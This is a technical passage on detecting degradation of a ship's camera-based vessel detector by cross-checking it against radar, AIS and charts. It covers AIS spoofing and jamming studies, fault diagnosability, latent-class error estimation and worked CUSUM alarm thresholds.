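| nothing | nothing | contact | AIS position wrong or out of date; two ships using one identity number | whether the reported position jumps |
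| contact | contact in the same place | contact elsewhere | satellite jamming or spoofing; error in own position or heading | whether one ship is displaced or all of them |
| contact, off by an angle | contact | contact | misaligned camera | whether the angle is the same for every ship |

Several rows fit either a camera fault or a harmless cause, so a single contact rarely shows which channel is at fault. Counting misses over a longer period helps, but the count can also mislead. Suppose that in one day radar tracks 180 small boats without AIS and 20 wave echoes, all within the camera's reliable range. A healthy detector misses 10% of the boats, or 18, and correctly reports nothing for the 20 echoes. Because the echoes are also counted as misses, the measured miss rate is 38 out of 200, or 19%. If salt on the lens raises the true miss rate to 40%, the measured rate becomes 92 out of 200,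 or 46%. If the lens stays clean but a rising wind produces 120 wave echoes, the measured rate is 138 out of 300, which is also 46%.

AIS can separate these two cases. Waves don't broadcast AIS messages, so among ships that both radar and AIS report, the miss rate would rise with the salted lens but not with the wind. This is a good reason to keep separate miss rates for contacts with and without AIS.

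If the camera seems to be at fault, where the misses appear in the image narrows down the cause. Glare moves across the image as the ship turns, while salt stays in the same place. Timing also helps, because the extra misses from a bad software update begin on a known date.

Camera and radar both measure directions relative to the ship, but placing an AIS contact in the image requires the ship's own position and heading. A shifted camera mount therefore rotates the camera's detections away from both radar and AIS, while a compass error rotates the AIS contacts away from both camera and radar. An error in the ship's own position shifts every AIS contact by the same distance, so the angular error is larger for nearer ships. A 100 m error across the line of sight amounts to 5.7° at 1 km and 0.6° at 10 km.

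### AIS gaps, jamming and spoofing

The share of vessels without AIS data depends on location. It was about a quarter in Holst and colleagues' river sample, and could be much higher in a harbour full of yachts or much lower far offshore.

Even a ship that does transmit can report the wrong position. Jamming drowns out satellite-navigation signals with radio noise, and spoofing replaces them with false ones. Park, Cho and Son (2026), in *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring*, searched for both in about 966 million AIS messages from 37,460 vessels off South Korea in November and December 2024. They looked for positions that implied a speed above 30 m/s (58 knots), and for gaps of at least a minute that were more than three times the vessel's usual interval between messages.

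Most of what they found had other causes:

| Finding | Vessels | Share of vessels |
|---|---|---|
| Old data sent again with a new time | 12,709 | 33.93% |
| One identity number in use in two places | 144 | 0.38% |
| Lasting position fault on one vessel | 76 | 0.20% |
| Brief position fault on one vessel | 2,157 | 5.76% |
| Pattern consistent with spoofing | 134 | 0.36% |
| Pattern consistent with jamming | 340 | 0.91% |

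The percentages count any vessel that had the problem at least once in two months. Retransmission of old data affected a third of the vessels but only about 0.25% of the messages. The 76 vessels with lasting faults produced 870,261 suspicious positions, compared with 424 in all the spoofing-like events. On these figures, a wrong AIS position is far more likely to come from faulty equipment on a nearby ship than from an attack.

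Some AIS messages repeat old data with a timestamp that appears recent, so a limit on the age of reports doesn't remove them. In one example from the paper, a vessel moving at 7.1 m/s appeared again at a position 57 seconds old, about 400 m behind its true position. A camera check would search empty sea there. Park and colleagues remove messages from a vessel under way that exactly repeat an earlier position, speed and course, and a ship's program can do the same. Their data came from a national archive, so relays on shore may have caused some of the repeats, and a ship that receives AIS messages directly from nearby vessels may get fewer.

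One vessel's strange track cannot establish interference, because a faulty transponder can produce the same track. The Korean study therefore counted only cases where several vessels behaved strangely within about 10 km and 30 minutes of each other, and where at least 60% of the vessels in the group were affected. The researchers also checked whether AIS messages from elsewhere kept arriving during an outage. If those had stopped too, they attributed the outage to the receiving system. This left 48 spoofing-like and 98 jamming-like events. No list of confirmed incidents exists to check them against. The researchers chose the period because South Korea's military had reported GPS jamming then, so the totals are not typical of other waters.

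The same reasoning applies to the vessels within radio range. If one AIS contact sits a mile from its radar echo, the likely fault is on that vessel. If ten contacts all shift together, the cause may instead be interference or an error in the ship's own position. If every AIS contact disappears while the ship's own satellite position remains good, its AIS receiver or antenna has probably failed. Park and colleagues cite spoofing in the eastern Mediterranean in 2023–2024 that made more than 100 vessels appear to be at airports at the same time. A camera check that relied on AIS alone would lose nearly all its evidence in such an area, but radar would still show where the ships were.

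### How many faults the channels can locate

In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) distinguish fault detection (finding that something in a system is faulty) from fault identification (finding which part is faulty). They count a neural network as faulty if it runs without error but gives a wrong answer, which is how camera detectors usually fail.

As with satellite receivers, identifying the faulty channel takes more redundancy than detecting that a fault exists. In *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2021) use a theory of how much more is needed. It comes from earlier research on multiprocessor computers, where engineers had to find the faulty processor by having the processors test one another. They draw the system as a diagnostic graph, in which each point is a module and each link is a test where one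 module compares its output with another's and records a pass or a fail. The theory assumes that a healthy module's test results are always correct, and that a faulty module's may be right or wrong.

A system is κ-diagnosable if the test results always identify every faulty module, provided that no more than κ modules are faulty. With $n$ modules, this requires

$$\kappa \le \frac{n-1}{2}$$

and every module must also be tested by at least κ others. A further condition concerns how the tests are spread. For a single fault, it requires any group of $n-2$ modules to test at least one module outside the group.

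With two channels, the formula gives $\kappa \le 0.5$, so they cannot locate any faults. A disagreement between camera and radar looks the same whichever one is wrong. Three channels can locate at most one fault. If the camera disagrees with both radar and AIS while those two agree, the camera is the faulty channel, provided only one channel is faulty. If all three pairs disagree, at least two channels must be faulty, because two healthy channels would have agreed, but the comparisons do not show which ones.

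The pattern that points to a camera fault would also arise if radar and AIS were wrong in the same way. Antonante and colleagues offer algorithms that resolve such cases by choosing the smallest set of faults that explains the results. They also offer probabilistic versions, which seem better suited to a ship because the chance of a fault changes with place and weather. For instance, an AIS fault is a real possibility in an area of known jamming.

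The assumption that a healthy module always judges correctly does not always hold at sea. A healthy AIS receiver has no information about a kayak that carries no AIS, so it cannot confirm or refute a detection of one. For such craft, only camera and radar remain, and a disagreement between two channels is not enough to locate a fault. The theoretical result that three channels can locate one fault therefore applies only to vessels that all three should report.

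Adding channels helps only if they test one another enough. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020), an earlier version of the work, gives the example of five processors in a ring, each testing the next. The formula allows two faults, but the ring can locate just one because each processor has only one tester. If two processors may be faulty, different sets of faults can produce the same test results. To locate two simultaneous faults, a ship would need at least five channels, such as a thermal camera and a lidar as well as the usual three, and would have to compare each with at least two others. The method would still not help if all the channels failed together.

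Repeated readings can also raise the number of faults that can be located, because a real object cannot jump from one moment to the next. Antonante and colleagues built a graph from four object lists, one each from a car's camera, lidar and radar and one fused from all three, and it could locate one fault. Joining two successive sets of lists gave eight points and raised the limit to two faults. However, each reading is a separate point in the joined graph, so a camera that is blind both times counts as two faults. The improvement is therefore most useful for brief faults and less useful for salt on a lens, which lasts for hours.

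### What the car experiments found

The 2021 experiments used a simulated car running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. The 40 runs covered clear daylight, rain, night and traffic, and an overturned truck blocked the lane in half of them. Apollo failed to detect the truck in 70% of those cases, which led to 14 collisions. The monitor compared the object lists and treated a disagreement in the car's own lane as severe. Depending on the scenario, between 91.5% and 100% of the severe alarms came when a collision was less than 20 seconds away. On average the alarm came about four seconds before impact, which is enough time for a car to make an emergency stop but far too little for most ships.

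These runs tested only whether the monitor could detect a fault. In a second test, the researchers corrupted the car's GPS readings for 0.1 to 0.4 seconds and also measured whether the monitor could locate the fault. It detected every fault. It correctly identified the faulty outputs 46.43% of the time when it used two successive sets of readings, and never when it used a single set. Locating the fault was difficult because Apollo's fused position had incorporated the bad GPS reading, so two outputs were wrong in a graph that could locate only one. On a ship, fused tracks would cause the same problem if the program treated them as another independent channel.

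This work predates 2025 and used simulated cars. The 70% figure is for one version of one driving system faced with a deliberately difficult object, so it is weak evidence about current ship detectors. The limit of $(n-1)/2$ is a mathematical result, so it also applies to better detectors.

### Diagnosing the ship's own navigation sensors

AIS contacts can only be compared with the camera if the ship's own position and heading are right, so checking those sensors rules out one common explanation for disagreement. *Multiple sensor fault diagnosis for safe navigation of autonomous surface vessels* (Dhyani, van der El and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check for position, heading, velocity and course.

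Their method uses observers, which are programs that simulate the ship's motion, usually from its rudder or thruster commands, and continually correct the simulation towards the sensor readings. The residual is the difference between a reading and the simulated value. At each moment the program calculates the largest residual that sensor noise, wind and shallow water could cause without a fault, and it records a violation if the actual residual is larger. Because this adaptive threshold changes with conditions, it should produce no false alarms as long as noise and outside forces stay within the assumed limits.

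Four monitoring modules use overlapping groups of sensors and produce six residuals in total. The program checks which residuals violate their thresholds and compares that pattern with a fault signature matrix. The matrix has a column for each of the 15 possible combinations of faults in the four measurements. Each entry shows whether that combination should violate a given threshold, should not, or might do so only weakly. The program then lists every combination that fits the observed pattern, and this list is called the diagnosis set.

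The researchers tested this in simulation on two vessels. On a river pusher-barge, the compass failed after 200 seconds and the satellite position after 500, and violations followed within 0.1 seconds in both cases. The final diagnosis was either a compass fault alone or faults in both compass and position. A compass error can also disturb the position residual, so the program could not confirm the position fault, although it was real. The paper describes this as isolating the faulty sensors, which slightly overstates the result. On a 28.65 m passenger ferry, the velocity readings froze after 150 seconds, and the program detected this 13 seconds later. It identified the velocity sensor but could not rule out an additional course fault.

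The design covers only lasting faults in the ship's own navigation sensors, and the researchers have yet to validate it at sea in waves and tidal currents. It also can't be applied directly to a camera detector, because a program can predict a ship's heading from its rudder angle, but no comparable model predicts how many other vessels should be in view. The diagnosis set does transfer well, since a camera check that reports "camera, or radar and AIS together" is more useful than one that always names a single faulty channel.

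### Matching radar to the chart

In *Cyber-resilience for marine navigation by information fusion and change detection* (2022), Dagdilelis, Blanke and colleagues check the ship's satellite position against land. Their program extracts the shoreline from a radar scan and searches for the position and heading at which that shoreline best fits the electronic chart. It can then match buoys on the radar to charted buoys for a more precise position. In sea trials in Denmark's South Funen Archipelago, the difference between the radar and satellite positions had a standard deviation of 61 m with the shoreline and 21 m with buoys. Only some waters have enough buoys with radar reflectors, so the alarm uses the shoreline alone.

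The normal difference between the two positions varies with the shape of the coast and the accuracy of the chart, so the program uses no fixed baseline. It compares the differences in a window of several minutes with those in another window, separated by a gap, and raises an alarm if their distributions differ too much. The researchers added a simulated spoofing attack to the recorded data, shifting the satellite position sideways by 20 m per minute. In the case they describe in detail, one statistical test detected the attack after 5.8 minutes, when the position was 116 m wrong, and another after 9 minutes, when it was 180 m wrong.

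Comparison with traffic might reveal such an attack sooner. At 2 km, an error of 52 m across the line of sight shifts an AIS contact by 1.5°, which puts it outside the matching gate used in an earlier example. An attack of this speed would produce that error in 2.6 minutes. AIS contacts would then match neither the camera nor the radar, and the chart comparison would later show that the error was in the ship's own position.

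Adding the chart gives four tests, and their results form a small fault signature matrix for the camera check:

| Fault | Camera–radar | Camera–AIS | Radar–AIS | Radar–chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera degraded or misaligned | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Radar clutter | fail | pass | fail | may fail |
| Another ship's AIS position wrong | pass | fails for that ship | fails for that ship | pass |
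| Own satellite position wrong | pass | fails for all ships | fails for all ships | fail |
| Own compass wrong | pass | fails for all ships | fails for all ships | fails if it compares heading |

The chart test works only with land in radar range, and Dagdilelis and colleagues built it to check satellite navigation, not cameras. Charted objects could in principle test a camera too. A healthy detector should report a lighthouse or large buoy at a known position, provided that its training included such objects, so the program could use them to check the camera when there is no traffic.

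### Estimating the miss rate without ground truth

Even when the camera is clearly the faulty channel, its measured miss rate differs from its true miss rate because radar and AIS make mistakes too. Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate imperfect tests for a disease without a perfect one to compare them with. Latent-class models estimate all the error rates together from how often the tests agree. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Silence Is Not Assurance*, credit the approach to a 1980 paper by Hui and Walter and apply it to lane-keeping assistance in production cars.

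Suppose that three channels each report either a vessel (1) or nothing (0). Let $\pi$ be the share of cases in which a vessel is really there. Let $Se_k$ be channel $k$'s sensitivity, the chance that it reports a vessel that is there, and $Sp_k$ its specificity, the chance that it reports nothing when there is none. The probability of a pattern of reports $s$ is then

$$P(s) = \pi\,a_1 a_2 a_3 + (1-\pi)\,b_1 b_2 b_3$$

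If channel $k$ reports a vessel, $a_k = Se_k$ and $b_k = 1 - Sp_k$. If it reports nothing, $a_k = 1 - Se_k$ and $b_k = Sp_k$.

Three channels produce eight possible patterns. Their frequencies add up to one, so only seven are independent. The model also has seven unknowns: $\pi$, three sensitivities and three specificities. A computer can then search for the values that best fit the observed frequencies. Two channels give only three independent frequencies for five unknowns, so they are not enough by themselves. Data from two areas with different amounts of traffic would give six independent frequencies for six unknowns, but only if each channel's error rates were the same in both areas.

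The formula multiplies the channels' probabilities together, which assumes that their errors are independent given whether a vessel is present. If two channels tend to miss the same vessels, they agree more often than they would if their errors were independent, and the model overestimates their accuracy.

Yang and colleagues used 39,800 seconds of driving in 13 vehicle models to study how often the dashboard showed that the car could not detect the lane markings well. Their three signals were the dashboard status, the confidence of a separate windscreen camera, and the driver's steering force. Their model estimated that perception of the markings was degraded 13% of the time. The dashboard showed the problem in 47% of those seconds (95% interval 34% to 62%), and the separate camera's confidence was low in 80%.

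The car's own system and the added camera viewed the same road, so scenes that were hard for one were probably hard for the other. With three signals, the model uses all seven available numbers and has none left to estimate this correlation. Assuming fixed values for the correlation instead lowered the dashboard's estimated sensitivity to between 39% and 45%. There were no human labels to check these estimates against. The estimated "true" state also followed the added camera so closely that treating that camera as correct gave almost the same answer, 45%. The model was a useful check on the result but added little new information.

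A ship's program starts from a list of contacts, so it never records the pattern in which all three channels report nothing. The other seven patterns give only six independent frequencies, which is too few to solve for seven unknowns. One remedy is to divide the water around the ship into cells by bearing and distance, and to record whether each channel reports a vessel in each cell. Cells where no channel reports a vessel then supply the missing pattern, although the result depends on choosing a sensible cell size.

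### A worked estimate: 180 of 200 contacts

A simpler method is to trust radar and AIS when they agree. Suppose they confirm 200 separate contacts that should be visible to the camera, and the camera detector reports 180 of them. Its recall, the share of real vessels it reports, is about 90%, and its miss rate is about 10%.

The uncertainty follows from the Wilson interval, a standard formula for a proportion $\hat p$ observed in $n$ independent cases:

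$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p = 0.9$, $n = 200$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95% confidence interval for recall is 85% to 93%. The 200 cases have to be different encounters. If they were 20 images each of 10 ships, with a correlation of 0.5 between images of the same ship, they would carry only as much information as about 19 independent cases, and the interval would widen to 69% to 97%.

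Some of the 20 misses may also be pairing errors. At NavEYE's error rate in open water, the detector's real recall could be about 93%.

The larger problem is that the estimate covers only vessels that carry AIS, which are mostly large. The table shows how misleading this can be for an invented population of 100 large ships and 100 small boats. Radar tracks all the large ships, and all of them carry AIS. One small boat in ten carries AIS, and radar tracks 60% of the small boats whether or not they carry it. The camera reports 92% of the large ships and half of the small boats.

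| Vessels counted | Total | Camera reports | Apparent recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by radar and AIS | 106 | 95 | 90% |
| Tracked by radar | 160 | 122 | 76% |
| All vessels | 200 | 142 | 71% |

The camera's errors are independent of the radar's within each size group. The overall estimates are still too high because small boats are hard for both sensors to detect and seldom carry AIS. A latent-class model that ignored size could produce the same error.

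Grouping the contacts by apparent size in the image removes part of this bias. For small boats without AIS, the program could count only radar tracks that last several minutes and move steadily. This excludes most wave echoes but also favours boats that radar tracks well. To get a less biased figure, people would have to label a random sample of recorded images or run a small test boat past the camera repeatedly at known distances. Until then, the ship's safety documents should label the 90% figure "vessels with AIS" wherever it appears.

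## Setting the alarm threshold

A healthy camera detector that misses 5% of the ships it should report will sometimes miss two or three in a row by chance. If the alarm sounds at every such run, the crew will soon ignore it, but if it sounds only when failure is nearly certain, the camera may be unreliable for hours before anyone knows. To balance these risks, a designer can measure the baseline miss rate in each set of conditions, choose the smallest degradation worth detecting, decide how many false alarms the crew can tolerate, and calculate the threshold from the results.

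### Measuring the baseline

The examples here use the camera miss rate, which is the share of contacts expected to be visible that the detector fails to report. Its baseline has to be measured with the same matching program and detector version that the ship will use, because the measured rate includes pairing errors as well as real misses. Someone also has to confirm that the lens was clean and the mount straight during the baseline recording.

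The baseline varies with light, sea state, distance and type of traffic. Dividing light into two classes and each of the others into three gives 54 groups. Collecting 200 contacts per group, or 10,800 in total, would take 900 hours at 12 contacts an hour, and longer in practice because traffic won't be spread evenly across the groups. Even then, 200 contacts give only a rough estimate of the miss rate. If the detector misses 5% of them, the 95% Wilson interval for the true rate runs from 2.7% to 9.0%. With 2,000 contacts, it runs from 4.1% to 6.0%.

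A designer can merge groups with similar rates. Another option is a logistic regression that uses a contact's width in pixels, the light, the sea state and the type of traffic to predict the probability that a healthy camera misses it. The regression needs a few coefficients instead of 54 separate rates, but its predictions can be wrong for combinations that the recordings barely cover, such as small boats at night in a high sea.

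### Choosing the degradation and the false-alarm limit

Ferreira and colleagues describe how engineers turn a safety objective into something a monitor can check. For a factory robot whose objective is "must not collide with a human", the monitor can compare the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle. They warn that such checks are harder to derive for learned perception. On a ship, the safety argument for the collision-avoidance software might rest on the assumption that the camera reports at least 80% of the vessels within its reliable range, which would make a miss rate of 20% the smallest degradation that matters.

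One false alarm per 1,000 hours is about nine a year for a ship that runs the check continuously. Dagdilelis and colleagues set a stricter limit of one a year for their check of satellite position against the radar shoreline. With a reading every 4.96 seconds, this allows a false-alarm probability of about 1.6 in 10 million per reading. They take the threshold from the distribution of their test statistic in healthy data, but a healthy record would have to last about a year to contain even one value that extreme. With a shorter record, the threshold is just the largest value in it. When false alarms must be rare, a test with a proven bound on its false-alarm rate is safer.

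The limit on false alarms has to cover all the tests on board combined. If ten tests run in parallel, for example on different rates and different parts of the image, and each gives one false alarm per 1,000 hours, the crew may get one every 100 hours.

Kuhn, Mandjes and Taimre (2018), in *Practical Aspects of False Alarm Control for Change Point Detection*, argue that fixing the mean time to a false alarm does not in general control how many occur. Even if false alarms come at a constant rate, a mean of 1,000 hours leaves a 9.5% chance of at least one during a 100-hour voyage. *Changepoint detection for dependent Gaussian sequences* (2013) instead limits the probability of a false alarm in any window of a given length. At a constant rate, a limit of 1% per 100-hour voyage would require a mean of about 10,000 hours.

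### Four ways to test for a rise

Let $x_i$ be 1 if the detector misses contact $i$ and 0 if it reports it. For now, each contact is a separate encounter with a different ship, the baseline miss rate is 5%, and 200 contacts pass each hour.

The simplest test is a fixed limit on separate batches, as in the control charts that Walter Shewhart introduced for factories. The program counts the misses in each batch of $n$ contacts and raises an alarm if there are at least $c$:

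$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i \ge c$$

There are 4,000 batches of 50 contacts in 1,000 hours. A healthy detector misses nine or more contacts in about one batch in 1,300, so a limit of nine would cause false alarms too often. It misses ten or more in about one batch in 6,300, so the limit is ten. If the miss rate rises to 20%, each batch has a 56% chance of reaching the limit, and the alarm takes 27 minutes on average. A rise to 10% takes about ten hours to detect, because each new batch starts the count from zero.

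This test is easy to explain and audit. Its weakness with small, lasting changes also appears in real data. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) compares two charts on escalator faults and repair times. The single-observation chart never raised an alarm, even with a limit loose enough to allow a false alarm every 50 observations. The chart that accumulated evidence across observations passed a much stricter limit by the 16th.

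A sliding window updates the proportion after every contact:

$$\hat p_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=t-n+1}^{t} x_i$$

An officer can read this figure directly as the recent miss rate, and the program doesn't have to wait for a batch to end. But checking more often causes more false alarms. With the same limit of ten misses in 50, they would come roughly every 260 hours, and the limit has to rise to 11 to bring the mean time between them back above 1,000 hours. The window length also trades response time against sensitivity, as *Attack-Aware Multi-Sensor Integration Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation Systems* (2017) notes for a similar test.

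Alarm thresholds from other fields rarely transfer to cameras at sea. *Robust Air Data Sensor Fault Diagnosis With Enhanced Fault Sensitivity* (2016) declares an aircraft's airspeed sensor faulty if its error measure exceeds the threshold at least three times in the last ten readings. This rule suits a sensor that almost never exceeds the threshold when healthy. If a working camera misses 5% of contacts, an alarm set at three misses in ten would go off falsely about every two hours.

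An exponentially weighted average gives recent contacts more weight and needs no stored window:

$$Z_t = \lambda x_t + (1-\lambda) Z_{t-1}$$

The alarm sounds when

$$Z_t > p_0 + L\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{2-\lambda}\,p_0(1-p_0)}$$

Here $p_0$ is the baseline and $L$ is the number of standard deviations the average may rise above it. With $\lambda = 0.04$, the average mostly reflects the last 50 or so contacts, and a miss 50 contacts ago has 13% of the weight of a new one. The average gives a smooth curve for a display, and old misses fade from it gradually instead of dropping out suddenly.

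The usual setting for $L$ would be far too sensitive. *Bayesian EWMA and CUSUM Control Charts Under Different Loss Functions* (2020) and *Model based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (2019) both set their limits to give a healthy process about 370 observations between false alarms, which corresponds to the traditional three standard deviations. At 200 contacts an hour, false alarms would come less than two hours apart on average. A designer has to find a higher $L$ by simulation, because misses at a 5% baseline don't follow a normal distribution.

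The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, scores each contact by how much more likely the result is with a degraded camera than with a healthy one. If $p_1$ is the degraded miss rate, the score is

$$\ell_t = \begin{cases}\ln(p_1/p_0) & \text{for a miss}\\[2pt] \ln\big((1-p_1)/(1-p_0)\big) & \text{for a hit}\end{cases}$$

and the running total is

$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + \ell_t)$$

The system raises an alarm when the total $W_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. The total tends to fall and stay near zero while the camera is healthy, and to climb once the camera degrades. Because $W_t$ cannot fall below zero, months of good performance can't push it so low that a later failure goes unnoticed.

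E. S. Page devised the CUSUM test for quality control. *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026) traces its use with yes-or-no outcomes, including work by Steiner and colleagues on whether a surgeon's patients had begun to die more often. That problem resembles detecting camera failure because results are sparse, the normal rate is known and an answer is needed quickly. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) reports that no test with the same mean time to a false alarm has a shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM. The proof assumes that observations are independent and that the rates before and after the change are known. Neither assumption fully holds on a ship.

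### A worked CUSUM threshold

With a baseline of 5% and a degraded rate of 20%, each miss adds $\ln 4 = 1.386$ and each hit subtracts 0.172. A healthy camera changes the total by an average of $-0.094$ per contact, and a degraded one by

$$D = 0.2 \times 1.386 - 0.8 \times 0.172 = 0.140$$

For the threshold, *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) states a bound that holds for any $h$ above zero: the mean time to a false alarm is at least $e^h$ observations. One false alarm per 1,000 hours at 200 contacts an hour means 200,000 contacts, so

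$$h = \ln 200{,}000 = 12.2$$

The average delay is then about $h/D = 12.2/0.140$, or 87 contacts, which take 26 minutes. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains $h$ as the amount of evidence the test must collect, which is set by the false-alarm limit, and $D$ as the amount each observation supplies. The paper studies how to detect when a language model starts to produce false statements. There, each word fragment supplies about 3.5 units of evidence, 25 times as much as one contact at sea.

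If the camera goes completely blind, nine consecutive misses trigger an alarm in less than three minutes. Smaller degradations take much longer to detect. The CUSUM total tends to climb only when the miss rate is above 11%, so at 10% an alarm depends on a chance run of misses and takes about seven hours on average. A CUSUM designed for a rise to 10% would need about 590 contacts, or three hours. The program can run both CUSUMs if they share the false-alarm limit.

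A brief problem may end before it triggers an alarm. About 33 ships pass during ten minutes of glare, and if the camera misses 20% of them, the total rises by only 4.7. If the glare raises the miss rate to 60%, the alarm comes after about five minutes. *Practical Properties of the CUSUM Process* (2025) treats such temporary changes as a separate problem and sets the threshold by the probability of a false alarm over a fixed span.

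The bound $e^h$ is cautious. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) describes how to calculate the mean time more exactly by treating the running total as a Markov chain, a process that moves between a limited number of levels with known probabilities. For this example, the calculation gives a mean of roughly 18,000 hours, not 1,000, so a threshold of about 9.3 would meet the target and cut the delay to about 20 minutes.

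Saving those six minutes would give up margin that protects against an error in the baseline. If the healthy miss rate is really 8%, the mean time between false alarms at $h = 12.2$ falls from about 18,000 hours to about 60, and at $h = 9.3$ it falls to about 16 hours. A baseline measured from 200 contacts could easily be wrong by this much, so better baseline data would help a designer more than a more exact threshold.

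### Quiet water

At 12 contacts an hour, there are only 12,000 contacts in 1,000 hours. The threshold falls to $h = \ln 12{,}000 = 9.4$ and the delay to about 67 contacts, but those contacts now take 5.6 hours to arrive. The table shows the same calculation for other false-alarm limits.

| Mean time to a false alarm, at least | 200 contacts an hour | 12 contacts an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | $h$ = 9.9; 71 contacts; 21 minutes | $h$ = 7.1; 51 contacts; 4.2 hours |
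| 1,000 hours | $h$ = 12.2; 87 contacts; 26 minutes | $h$ = 9.4; 67 contacts; 5.6 hours |
| 10,000 hours | $h$ = 14.5; 104 contacts; 31 minutes | $h$ = 11.7; 84 contacts; 7.0 hours |

Accepting ten times as many false alarms detects a failure only about 16 contacts sooner, so a more sensitive setting can't make up for a lack of traffic. At one contact an hour, even the 1,000-hour setting would take about two days to detect a failure. Two hundred separate encounters an hour would mean a very busy port approach, and most ships spend most of their time in much quieter water.

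In such water the check works more like a daily inspection than a live alarm. It can find salt that has built up since the last port and detect a blind camera after seven misses, which take 35 minutes at 12 contacts an hour. But it may not detect a moderate degradation before the next close encounter. For that, the ship needs other evidence, such as charted lighthouses and buoys, or a scheduled cleaning and inspection of the lens.

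The display also has to show whether a low total is based on recent contacts. If a ship leaves a busy strait with $W = 0$ and meets no other ships for ten hours, the total is still zero, but nothing has tested the camera since. Showing the number of contacts in the past few hours beside the total would make this clear.

### One total for mixed conditions

Separate totals for each group of conditions would make the wait even longer, since each would receive only part of the traffic. Medicine offers a better method. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes a risk-adjusted CUSUM for hospitals, which allows for the fact that some patients are more likely to die than others whoever treats them. A ship's program can likewise give each contact its own healthy miss probability $p_i$ and test whether the odds of a miss have risen by a common factor $R$:

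$$\ell_i = x_i \ln R - \ln(1 - p_i + R\,p_i)$$

A rise from 5% to 20% corresponds to $R = 4.75$. The table applies this factor to three illustrative contacts.

| Contact | Healthy miss rate | Degraded miss rate | A miss adds | A hit subtracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large ship by day | 1% | 4.6% | 1.52 | 0.04 |
| Typical contact | 5% | 20% | 1.39 | 0.17 |
| Small boat at dusk | 30% | 67% | 0.80 | 0.75 |

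Missing a large ship in daylight is therefore stronger evidence of camera failure than missing a small boat at dusk, while reporting the small boat is strong evidence that the camera works. All the scores go into one total, and the bound $e^h$ still holds if the individual probabilities are right. The assumption of a common factor is more doubtful because haze may hide distant ships while leaving nearby ones clear, so a designer should test the method on recordings of several kinds of degradation.

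### Correlated looks at the same ship

The calculation fails badly if the program scores every image as a new contact. At one image per second, nine misses of the same dark hull push the total past 12.2 in nine seconds. If a healthy detector misses 5% of ships for the whole encounter, a ship with 12 encounters an hour would get a false alarm about every 1.7 hours.

One correction is to divide each score by the number of images that together carry as much information as one independent contact. For 600 images with an average correlation of 0.1, that divisor is about 61. A ship missed for the full ten minutes would then add 13.7, still enough to trigger an alarm by itself. With a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is about 300 and the same ship adds 2.8. The result depends heavily on the correlation, which the designer knows only roughly and should set near one when misses are persistent.

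Scoring each encounter only once is safer, for example after the contact should have been visible to the camera for two minutes. This adds a two-minute delay but fits the test's assumptions much better. Misses on different contacts can still be related. A rain squall may hide five ships at once, and five misses add 6.9 to the score, more than half the threshold.

The designer should test the threshold on recorded data. A program can replay healthy encounters in thousands of random orders and count the alarms. It keeps each encounter whole and groups encounters by hour so that those with the same weather stay together. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2017) also uses random simulation to estimate the mean time to a false alarm and the detection delay when each reading depends on the one before, because the equations it derives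 for them have no analytic solution.

### When the baseline is wrong or moves

Suppose the crew records the baseline with salt already on the lens and the detector misses 15% of contacts. With the same factor of 4.75, the program would treat 46% as the degraded rate, and the total would tend to fall at any miss rate below 29%. The miss rate could then stay well above the safety argument's 20% limit without triggering an alarm. A second CUSUM that looks for a fall in the miss rate can reveal the mistake. If the rate drops sharply after someone cleans the lens, the old baseline was recorded with a dirty lens.

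A baseline that adapts to recent data has a similar weakness. If salt raises the miss rate steadily from 5% to 20% over three days, and the program updates its baseline as an exponential average with a time constant of 24 hours, the baseline lags by about five percentage points. At the end of the three days, the program compares a miss rate of 20% with a baseline of about 15% and finds only a small change.

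A baseline that adapts faster hides more of a gradual decline in the camera's detection rate. The detector that Dagdilelis and colleagues built for changing coastlines compares windows of 9 and 18 minutes, separated by a 10-minute gap. For the salted lens, the miss rates in those two windows would differ by about a tenth of a percentage point. A camera check should therefore use a fixed baseline from a verified clean period and change it only after another inspection.

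A fixed baseline causes false alarms when the ship enters water where even a healthy camera has a higher measured miss rate. If that rate is 5% at sea and 20% in a crowded channel, where pairing errors are common, the CUSUM in the worked example will raise an alarm about 26 minutes after the ship enters the channel, because the misses look the same as those of a degraded camera. *Quickest Change Detection with Confusing Change* (2024) studies problems like this, where only some changes should raise an alarm. It finds that a single CUSUM can give early false alarms in some cases and proposes two procedures that each combine two CUSUM statistics.

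In familiar areas there is an easier option, because the ship's position is available. The program can account for the type of water when it estimates how likely a healthy camera is to miss each contact, so the scores change at the channel entrance and the running total continues. This doesn't help on a first visit to a port with unusual traffic, where the program should widen its baseline estimate or report that it has no suitable baseline.

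### Hysteresis and separate limits for warning and action

An alarm that starts and stops at the same threshold will flicker. After nine misses the total is 12.5, and two hits can bring it back below 12.2. Hysteresis prevents this by ending the alarm at a lower total than the one that starts it, for example starting at 12.2 and ending at 4. A healthy camera lowers the total by 0.094 per contact on average, so a drop from 12.2 to 4 takes about 87 contacts, or 26 minutes in busy water.

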